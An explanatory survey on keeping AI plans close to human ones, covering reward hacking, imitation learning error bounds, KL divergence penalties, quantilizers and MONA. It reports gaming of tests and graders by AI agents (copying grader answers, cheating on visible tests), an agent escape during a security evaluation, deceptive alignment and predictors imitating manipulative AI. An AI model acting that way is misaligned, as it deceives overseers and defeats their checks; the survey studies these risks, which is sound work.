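# Keeping AI plans close to human-like plans: imitation, divergence penalties and foresighted approval

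## Why keep an AI's plans close to what people would do

In AI safety research, conservatism means keeping an AI system's plans close to those people would make, or would endorse before seeing how they turn out. A system that searches a very large number of possible plans for the one with the highest score may pick a harmful one, because the score is only a rough guide to what people want. Human reviewers may be unable to recognize the harm because they have never seen a plan like it. Keeping the system to more ordinary plans reduces this risk, but also excludes some unexpectedly good plans.

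In this literature, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action. Its policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which it chooses its next action given what it has seen. A plan is a course of action over several steps, whether or not the agent writes it out beforehand. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts its policy toward actions that led to higher rewards.

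The reward in such training is nearly always a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what the designers want. For example, the share of automated tests that a program passes is a proxy for whether the program works. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grid puzzles with one score that the agent observes and a hidden score that tracks what the designers intended. In a puzzle where the short route crosses a hazardous area, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged about 28 on the observed score and 13 on the hidden one. In another, a boat race around a circuit, the same model stopped going round and repeatedly stepped on and off a tile that gave a reward. When they trained smaller models by RL on puzzles of this kind, the gap between the scores widened.

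### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one action is the whole hack. For example, a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim, and the pleased user rates the answer highly. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an employee persuades the manager to set easy targets in January, then collects a bonus for beating them in December. Persuading the manager earns no bonus by itself, and December's work would have earned none against normal targets.

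Ordinary RL encourages the January conversation, and its objective shows why. At step i, in state sᵢ, it favours the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over the later steps j = i+1, …, T

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected sum of all later rewards up to the last step T, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the easy targets raise the December bonus by 10, training credits the conversation with 10, although its immediate reward was zero. The policy then moves toward having more such conversations, even if nobody intended or noticed it.

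Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to catch than single-step ones. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can spoil the evidence later used to judge the rest. Long plans can also carry the agent into situations no person knows well.

### Reward hacking in current agents

The problem has persisted as models have improved. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on agents built from six frontier models. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IT之家's *AI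 作弊率测试出炉* cites this as a well-known case of reward hacking.

Rates differ enormously between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 test scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, at 11%, while the runner-up had 39%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate differed between the two tests, so these figures depend on the test as well as the model.

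Telling agents not to cheat helps only a little. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, 57.1% of the judges' verdicts on final solutions were "reward hacking", and a prompt against it lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

Reward hacking probably grows with the number of steps, though the evidence is less clear than the headline results of these benchmarks suggest. The most direct test is *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 models from 2025 or earlier chains of up to seven tasks, each needing the output of the one before. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump mostly to the nature of the fifth task rather than to length itself. That task is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the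 agent can no longer check its own work. The samples are also small, with five chains of each length per model.

Difficulty may account for much of what looks like an effect of task length. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted ways to cheat in text games and found that hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games. In one of the games, Wordle, the harder version allowed fewer guesses, so it was also shorter. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks. The gap at the 90th percentile widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. But code size explains only a modest part of the variation (an R² of 0.21), and it does not measure the number of steps. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which suggests that the gap partly reflects failure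 at hard tasks rather than cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found at least one attempted exploit in 13.8% of 1,300 runs on software tasks with time limits of two to ten hours, but it included no short tasks for comparison. These results support the view that agents cheat more when honest work gets harder and when they cannot check it themselves. Long tasks tend to have both features, and none of the four studies separates their effects from that of the number of steps.

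These figures also include only cheats that a log, a judge or a hidden test can catch, and many of those are single-step hacks that happen to occur in long tasks. In one of Thaman's examples, an agent given a 50 MB service log to search finds a file of the grader's metadata and copies the answers from it. Anyone who reads the record can see what happened. Conservatism is meant for plans that a reviewer wouldn't recognise as bad even with the full record, and this kind of benchmark can't measure those. The case for conservatism therefore rests more on an argument than on a measured rate, and a game of Go illustrates that argument.

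### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world Go titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game baffled top players, who took it for a blunder. After the game they understood that it was brilliant. DeepMind had first trained the program on thousands of expert games and then let it play against versions of itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten a few months earlier, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this number is AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move. So AlphaGo played the move even though its model of human play predicted that almost no person would.

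People could rightly trust AlphaGo's Move 37 without understanding it. The rules of Go define exactly what counts as a win, and winning was what the designers wanted, so any move that raised the chance of winning was a good one, however odd it looked.

Most tasks have no such rule. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward is a proxy, an incomprehensible strategy with a high score has two possible explanations. The agent may have found a good strategy that people had missed, or it may have found a bad one that scores well because the score no longer tracks what people want. In both cases the reviewer sees a high score and a plan they don't understand, and they may not even realise that they need to ask which explanation is true.

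An agent that searches widely is more likely to pick a misjudged plan than one would guess, because scoring errors that are rare among all plans can be common among the top-scoring ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores a million plans, that ten of them are excellent, and that the scoring wrongly gives top marks to one bad plan in every 10,000. About 110 plans then share the top score, and about 100 of those are bad. A person who thinks of only 20 plans would come across a misjudged one about once in 500 attempts, though they would hardly ever find an excellent one either.

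The usual remedy for reward hacking is to change the reward after someone notices the bad behaviour, so it fails when nobody notices. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to make reviewers better at telling good behaviour from bad, so that they can keep up with stronger agents. Conservatism instead limits the agent to behaviour that reviewers can already judge.

### Two senses of "familiar"

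Designers can narrow an agent's plans in several ways. They can train it to imitate human planners, so that it produces the plan a careful person would. They can build a quantilizer, an agent that samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of a human-like distribution instead of taking the single best option. They can let the agent pursue the proxy reward but penalize it for diverging from a trusted policy, meaning behaviour that people are willing to rely on. Or they can use MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, which rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's forecast of how much it will help later. The overseer is the person, group or model that judges the agent's actions during training, and it must make the forecast before anyone sees the outcome.

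What counts as a familiar plan depends on the method. With imitation, quantilizing and divergence penalties, a plan is familiar if people, or a model of people, would be likely to produce it. With MONA, a plan is familiar if someone who looks at it in advance can see why it should work and endorses it.

The plans people are likely to make are not always the ones they would endorse. Drivers glance at their phones often enough that a faithful model of human driving would include the habit, yet no driving examiner would endorse it. Conversely, a warehouse route that none of the staff would have thought of may be obviously sensible once somebody draws it on the floor plan. Move 37 failed both tests at the time, since it was improbable and the experts who saw it took it for a mistake. Google DeepMind gives the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee Sedol's Move 78, which helped him win the fourth game.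 A filter that allowed only probable moves would have rejected Move 78 too, although a human thought of it and presumably endorsed it before playing it.

Judging plans by how likely people would be to follow them requires only data about what people do, but it picks up their bad habits along with the good ones. Judging plans by whether a person endorses them can let new ideas through, but the agent might mislead that person. Farquhar and colleagues accept that even under MONA, the agent has an incentive to make a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

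### Measuring the distance

For familiarity in the sense of likelihood there is a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let P(x) be the probability that the agent follows plan x. Let Q(x) be the probability under the base policy, which is the policy that designers actually use as their reference point and is often a learned approximation of the trusted policy. Then

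D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence compares how likely the agent and the base policy are to pick each plan. It is the average logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the base policy's, with each plan weighted by how often the agent picks it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the agent ever picks a plan to which the base policy gives zero probability.

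If a base policy would follow a plan with probability 0.01, and an agent follows it with probability 0.5 while reducing the probabilities of all other plans in proportion, the agent's KL divergence from the base policy is about 1.6 nats. The plan itself contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), about 1.96, and the remaining plans contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), about −0.34.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions in the same example gives about 0.64 nats. With the agent's distribution first, as above, the penalty is large for doing what people rarely do and small for leaving out what they often do. If an agent never does something the base policy does half the time, and keeps everything else in proportion, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In the reverse direction, it would be infinite.

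The penalty for rare behaviour grows slowly because of the logarithm in the formula. The penalty for making a 1-in-10,000 move such as Move 37 certain is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, and for a plan a hundred times rarer it is only 4.6 nats higher. The penalty also doesn't depend on how harmful the behaviour is. If the base policy gives a clever shortcut and a hidden fraud a probability of 0.01 each, raising either one to 0.5 incurs the same penalty of 1.6 nats.

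## Imitating human planners

The most conservative way to keep an agent's plans human-like is to have it copy people. Developers train a model to predict what a human planner would do next, and the agent takes the predicted action. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning.

In behaviour cloning, people carry out a task many times while developers record each situation and the action the person took in it. A model then learns to predict the action from the situation. A common training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives one of about 4.6. After training, the agent feeds its current situation into the model, draws an action from the predicted probabilities and carries it out. It repeats this with each new situation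 until the task ends.

This procedure uses no reward. The demonstrator need not be optimal, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. The aim is to do about as well as the demonstrator, measured by a standard the learner never sees.

Imitation is difficult partly because a person and an AI system rarely face the same situation. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests having the person operate the AI system by remote control, so that their actions have the same format as the system's own. The person may still act on information that the model lacks, such as what a customer said on the phone that morning, and the model then has to predict the action without the reason for it.

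### How errors accumulate

A model that rarely errs on recorded situations can err often in use, because demonstrations cover only the situations that people encountered. If the recorded drivers always kept to the middle of the lane, the model has no examples of steering back from the edge of the road. If a small error takes the car there, the model's next prediction is little better than a guess and may take the car further off course.

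Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classical bound. Let ε be the probability that the model picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets. An episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the model's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's, then

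J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

In an episode of T steps with an error rate of ε per step, the chance that the model leaves the expert's course is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may incur the full cost at every remaining step, up to T in all, so the expected extra cost is at most T²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, a model that stayed in familiar situations would make 0.1 mistakes on average, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10. At 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the highest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing. In some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of steps.

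Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers let the model act, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data, and retrain. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost falls to about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the model reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the extra cost in the 100-step example drops from 10 to 0.3.

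If nobody can undo the mistake, however, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, questioning the expert gives no improvement over behaviour cloning. DAgger therefore offers the weakest guarantee against irreversible mistakes, the kind a cautious designer most wants to prevent.

Foster and colleagues show that the imitator's loss need not grow quadratically with episode length, even if it never queries the expert. The logarithmic penalties add up over a whole episode, so training on enough demonstrations limits the chance of going wrong anywhere in it. If that chance is 1% and an episode is worth at most 100 points, the expected loss is about 1 point, whether the episode has ten steps or a thousand. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did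 not make the imitators worse.

These results require a model that can represent the expert's policy exactly, and they are strongest for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Human planners vary, and for such experts Foster and colleagues find that the quadratic growth can return when longer episodes have more at stake, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. An inexact model may be the bigger problem. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied imitation in settings where the learner cannot observe everything that matters, and its behaviour-cloned policies got markedly worse as episodes grew longer. The paper suggests that the main cause may be a model that cannot fit the expert, rather than too few demonstrations, so recording more people might not solve the problem.

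Errors can be even worse in physical control, where they can grow exponentially with episode length if actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). Predicting several actions at once and carrying them all out before observing the state again can reduce this growth. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) analyses a worst case in which errors can grow as 2^T over T steps if the model predicts one action at a time from the current state. With chunks of k actions, the growth is at most about (k+1)^(T/k), provided that the model fits the demonstrator over the whole chunk. Over 20 steps, chunks of five reduce the factor from about a million to about 1,300.

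Ross and colleagues' bound matters for safety as well as performance because it holds for any cost function with values between 0 and 1 per step, including one the designers never wrote down. If each harmful step counts as 1 and every other step as 0, the imitator's expected number of harmful steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. This is a meaningful guarantee for short tasks and accurate models, but the bound grows with the square of the task's length, so the case for safety in long plans has to rest on what kinds of errors an imitator makes.

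### The argument that imitation is safe

An imitator's training rewards it for matching people, whatever results they get. In the earlier example of the employee who talks the manager into easy targets, an imitator would have that conversation about as often as the demonstrators did, and a larger bonus would not change its training. Christiano says the appeal of such a "copycat" is the promise that it "never does anything you wouldn't do".

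Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this reasoning to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans extremely poorly. An advanced imitator is likely to imitate well, so it is unlikely to do this.

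The historical premise is true, but only of people with ordinary human abilities. Nobody has been able to work a thousand times faster than everyone else or coordinate with a million copies of themselves, so there is no record of what people would do with such abilities. A commenter in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. The premise about extinction is easier to accept, but it leaves out lesser harms, such as the embezzlement that will occur somewhere in a faithful imitation of a thousand accountants.

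Accumulating errors most threaten the premise that an advanced imitator imitates well. An agent that runs a company for a year will face many situations that no demonstrator faced, and predicting well in recorded situations doesn't guarantee predicting well in new ones. Still, bad imitation usually looks like incompetence. Taking control of humanity would require a long series of well-chosen actions, and accidental errors are very unlikely to produce one.

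For this reason, most of the six counterarguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut involve something inside the model that chooses the errors on purpose. The best known is deceptive alignment, in which training might produce a network with a goal-directed part that imitates people faithfully during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would need to believe that its outputs affect a lasting outside world, although nothing in its experience shows them doing so. They also argue that such a network must contain another part that works out what a human would do, and that during training the deceptive part would only approve that answer each time. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should gradually remove the deceptive part.

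They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", since it depends partly on how the network is built. The reasoning becomes more complicated if, for instance, both parts use the same parameters. The reply is plausible, but the paper includes no experiments to support it.

Cohen and Hutter attribute another counterargument to the AI researcher David Krueger, that a learner might settle on "achieve this goal optimally" because it is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". They answer that a good predictor has to account for all its data. People never pursue a goal by first taking over the world, so a model that expected them to would predict badly. This answer seems stronger than the one on deceptive alignment, because it relies only on the training data and not on the network's internal structure.

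Even if the whole argument succeeds, it does not cover the leading AI systems. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues describe all the cutting-edge language models of the time as RL agents kept close to a purely predictive base policy. The argument applies to that base policy at most. Cohen and Hutter consider agents trained with RL to plan over the long term far more dangerous than imitators, and they want regulators to treat the two separately.

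### When the imitator is weaker than the demonstrator

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano objects that imitators will often be unable to match people, and that the closest match they can manage may be a bad one. He imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot best imitates the person by knocking the blocks over every time.

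Under KL divergence, a robot that always fails is closer to the person than one that ever stacks the blocks slowly. The person fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a divergence from the person of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that ever does has infinite divergence. Swapping the two distributions doesn't help. The person usually stacks quickly, which the robot can't do, so every robot policy then has infinite divergence and the measure cannot rank slow success above failure.

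With longer plans, a partial imitation can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose an engineer moves a company's records to a new database, checks that they arrived intact, and deletes the old copy. An imitator might copy the move and the deletion perfectly but be unable to copy the check, which requires understanding the records. It takes only actions that the engineer took, yet it may destroy data that would have been safe if it had done nothing. Skilled people often take risks early in a plan because they know they can deal with the consequences later, but a weaker imitator can take the same risks without that ability.

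In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another of the Arbital essays, Christiano proposes that the demonstrator should work in a way that the machine can copy. In the game he describes, Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI system, each attempt a task, and Eva, another AI system, guesses whose attempt is whose. Hugh and Arthur both try to make their attempts hard to tell apart, but Hugh must always complete the task. In the block example, Hugh would start stacking slowly. Arthur could then no longer pass for Hugh by knocking the pile over, because Hugh's attempts always succeed. Only Hugh optimises for results in the world, so Christiano considers a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

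The game can teach Arthur only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they share no way of moving. The result may therefore be much weaker than either of them. Eva must also tell success from failure, and Hugh must understand her judgments well enough to adapt to them. In the database example, the game would help only if Hugh could find a way to check the records and Arthur could learn it.

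Christiano disagrees with Cohen and Hutter less than their conclusions suggest. Cohen and Hutter discuss an advanced imitator that people could hardly tell from a human. Christiano expects most realistic systems to be superhuman in some respects and worse than people in others, and so unable to imitate any rich activity exactly. The safety argument is much weaker for such systems.

### Imitating longer deliberation

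An agent that exactly imitates one person is limited to roughly that person's ability. Imitating people who have more time or more help is one way to exceed this limit. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano argues that demonstrators who use AI tools can far exceed unaided human ability, and that an imitator can learn from their demonstrations. For example, one AI system could handle a robot's basic movements while a person combines them into a complex task. A second AI system would then learn to imitate the pair.

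The helpers can also be imitations of the person. Suppose someone answers a hard question by splitting it into ten parts and giving each part to a copy of an imitator trained on their work. Counting the person's own session and one for each copy, the team's answer represents 11 sessions of one person's thinking. Developers train a new imitator on the team's answers, give the person ten copies of it, and repeat. If nothing is lost at any step, the second team's answer represents 111 sessions and the third team's 1,111.

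A text predictor might instead imitate one long piece of work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests giving a language model evidence that a researcher is starting a project, then asking it to predict what the researcher will have written a year later, so that the user gets a year's work without waiting for it. To predict well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have learned during that year.

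Both methods assume that people can solve the parts of a question separately and put the answers together, but some problems may require one person to keep everything in mind at once. Small errors in each imitation can also accumulate from one round to the next. Christiano's objection is especially strong here, because the team is by design more capable than the imitator that must copy it.

The classical bound on how much worse an imitator can perform than the people it imitates loosens as the work gets longer. Predicting ten times as many steps raises the bound a hundredfold. There are also no recordings of people thinking alone for a century or working in a team of a thousand copies of themselves, so the model would have to extrapolate. The people it imitates might also have become strange or careless under those conditions.

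### When the predictor imitates an AI

Hubinger and colleagues raise another problem for models that learn from text from all sources. If someone asks such a model for a plan better than any human would write, the model may correctly predict that the author is an AI. They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 was probably played by outstanding humans. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine.

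Asking for a better plan can quickly change the likely author from a person to an AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advanced AI wrote 1 in every 1,000 documents of some kind and people wrote the rest, and that 1 in 100 of the AI's documents contains a brilliant plan, compared with 1 in 10 million of the human ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an AI wrote a given brilliant plan are about 100 to 1, although people wrote nearly all the documents. Asking for an even better plan raises those odds further.

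The danger is that the predicted AI may have aims of its own and might write a plan that looks excellent and serves those aims. A faithful predictor would reproduce something like it. The predictor doesn't need to be superintelligent, since an approximate version of a manipulative plan could still do harm. Hubinger and colleagues add that this can happen even if the training data contain no text by a malign AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to such an AI existing.

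Hubinger and colleagues give only slight evidence from a real model. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a short essay on the future of AI and ended it with a line crediting "an AI writer", which suggests that the model treated its own text as the work of an AI. But they acknowledge that OpenAI's fine-tuning after the initial training may have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI.

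A related worry is that an imitator might mistake its own recent output for the opening of a story about a superintelligence, and then continue the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author would be writing that story, and no human author can write a takeover plan that works in reality. This is convincing when people produced all the training data, but less so for a model trained on the open internet, where machines wrote some of the text. It also doesn't address requests for work that only a machine could plausibly have done.

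One precaution is to remove AI-written text from the training data. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some will slip through and because a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants. Another precaution is to prompt the model with a description of a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But if the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to a superintelligence already existing and being able to fake whatever evidence the model sees, then describing a world less likely than that will make the superintelligence the more probable explanation.

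This limit also constrains attempts to imitate longer deliberation. Hubinger and colleagues warn against predicting a year of research and then feeding the output into the next prediction. A year's worth of research is far less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so each repetition makes the model more likely to predict an AI author. They prefer splitting the work among many short, separate predictions. But if each one independently has a probability p of imitating a deceptive AI, users should still expect to encounter one after about 1/p predictions.

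The remaining option is to request only work that some person or group of people could plausibly produce. Hubinger and colleagues still think that careful use of predictors is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They recommend making requests gradually more demanding, measuring the quality of the answers, and stopping as soon as it no longer improves. Beyond that point, more ambitious requests make the model more likely to predict text written by an AI, without producing better work.

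## Sampling from the better part of a human-like distribution

An imitator copies its demonstrators' poor plans as readily as their good ones. A quantilizer also draws plans from a human-like distribution, but only from the part that scores well. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the design in a 2016 paper. She wanted an agent that does better than the people it learns from while limiting the harm from errors in its score, including errors nobody knows about.

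### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer supplies a base distribution D, which gives each plan a probability, such as the probability that a person would choose it. The designer also supplies a score U(a), which estimates how good plan a is, and a fraction q, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and goes down the ranking until the plans it has passed have a total base probability of q. It then draws one plan from this group, in proportion to the base probabilities. Its probability of choosing plan a is therefore

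Q(a) = D(a) / q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

If a plan straddles the cut-off, it gets whatever probability is left over, so that the total is 1.

With q = 1, the quantilizer keeps every plan and so imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it chooses the highest-scoring plan with nonzero base probability. At any q, it never chooses a plan with zero base probability, however high the score.

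In the invented example from the first section, ten of a million plans were excellent and 100 were bad ones that wrongly received top marks. Suppose all the plans are equally likely under the base distribution. An agent that chooses among the top-scoring plans picks a bad one about 91% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the best 10,000 plans and picks a bad one 1% of the time, while an imitator does so 0.01% of the time. But the quantilizer finds an excellent plan only 0.1% of the time, so most of its advantage over imitation must come from the other 9,890 plans in the group, which may be merely good.

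### The bound on hidden cost

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Then the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

Σₐ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σₐ (D(a) / q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σₐ D(a) · c(a)

The last sum is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know what the hidden costs are, but the bound is only useful if the base distribution rarely causes serious harm.

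If the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative, no other rule does better. If a rule makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the human-like distribution, and all of the hidden cost lies in that plan, the rule's expected cost exceeds the bound. A rule that keeps to the bound for every possible cost function must therefore apply the same cap to every plan. Under that cap, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score by giving the top-scoring plans as much probability as the cap allows. A designer who knows more can improve on this. If only plans that move money could do hidden harm, for example, the agent could optimise freely among the rest.

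Adding a bonus for human-likeness to each plan's score and choosing the plan with the highest total gives no such protection. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that an agent following this rule puts all its probability on one plan. If people choose that plan one time in 1,000, the agent's expected hidden harm can be 1,000 times theirs. If actions are continuous, this multiple has no limit, because the probability that people choose any exact action is zero.

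### Repeated choices

Suppose a harmful plan has a base probability of one in a million. With q = 0.01, its probability is at most one in 10,000 per choice. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance that the agent picks it at least once is up to

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The base policy's chance over the same 1,000 choices is about 0.1%. The ratio is still under 100, but the risk is now too high if the harm is serious. To bring the risk back down to 0.1%, the designer would need a base policy that chooses the plan only once in 100 million choices.

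The guarantee weakens far more when the harm requires several steps. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, each of which looks harmless and scores well, and people take each step one time in ten, independently of the others. A person would then complete the fraud once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could complete it every time, because the fraudulent step can fill the entire top tenth of the distribution at each choice. Each step becomes at most ten times as likely, but the whole sequence becomes ten billion times as likely. In general, n separate choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by (1/q)ⁿ. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

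The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once over whole policies, drawing one from the top fraction and sticking to it. With q = 0.1, the fraud has a probability of at most one in a billion. However, the agent has to score complete policies before carrying any out, which requires a good model of the world. It also gains less than it would by quantilizing each step. If each of 100 steps adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the score, choosing each step from its top tenth raises the expected total ten times as much as choosing the whole policy from the top tenth.

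A compromise is to assume that hidden costs add up over time. Each state that the agent passes through has an unknown penalty, and the total cost is the sum of these penalties, with later ones counting for less. The designer then needs to limit only how much more time the agent spends in any state than the base policy does. A quantilal policy maximises

E[reward] − η · maxₛ ( Z(s) / Z₀(s) )

Here Z(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s, again with later time counting for less, and Z₀(s) is the base policy's share. η is the largest expected penalty that the designer thinks the base policy could incur. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that a computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, so the calculation is feasible for problems with a modest number of states.

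The assumption about costs can fail, however. A trading program that buys or sells one share a minute makes only choices that people make about half the time. Over a million minutes, its trades could still spell out a malicious program that another computer happens to record and run, and the harm could not be assigned to any single trade. Likewise, a quantilal policy would not guard against the ten-step fraud unless each state recorded the steps already taken. Recording the full history would solve this, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the length of the task.

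### When quantilizing beats imitating or optimising

Carey treats the true value of a plan as U(a) + I(a), where I(a) is the part that the score leaves out. I(a) can be positive or negative, and Carey assumes that the demonstrators lose at most k to it on average. The reasoning is that if a designer forgets to put something in the score, the demonstrators will usually still take care of it.

If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. Suppose plans score 50 on average, those in the top tenth average 80, those in the top hundredth average 90, and k is 1. This lower bound is 49 for imitation (q = 1), 70 for q = 0.1 and −10 for q = 0.01. If k is 5, the bound is 45 for imitation and 30 for q = 0.1. Quantilizing is therefore worthwhile when fairly common plans are much better than average and the demonstrators do little hidden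 harm.

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose a hospital scores night shifts by completed paperwork, and on half of them the nurses make extra rounds that nobody records. A shift has a hidden benefit of 1,000 with the extra rounds and a hidden loss of 1,000 without them, so the average is zero. Nurses who skip the rounds finish more paperwork, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would keep only their shifts and lose 1,000 every time. If the hidden benefit can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 1,000 in this example.

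If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, Carey proves that either imitating or optimising offers the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If neither is limited, only imitation offers any guarantee, because it alone preserves the balance between the demonstrators' hidden benefits and hidden harms. Assuming no limit on either is more realistic for an agent running a company or a research programme. Quantilizing is better suited to narrow tasks where a score may overrate a plan but is unlikely to underrate one by much.

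### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy reward differed from the true one. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line on a hill as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball video game where a player can score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy was the game's score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball.

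People supplied 901 runs of the car task, 3,835 of the hopping task and 380 of pinball. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to imitate them. This amounts to quantilizing over whole episodes. Carey compared the quantilizers' results, averaged over five training runs, with those from imitating all the human runs and from an RL agent that pursued the proxy.

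The RL agents hacked the proxy in all three tasks, getting a high proxy reward and a low true one. The car stayed on the hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better on every task.

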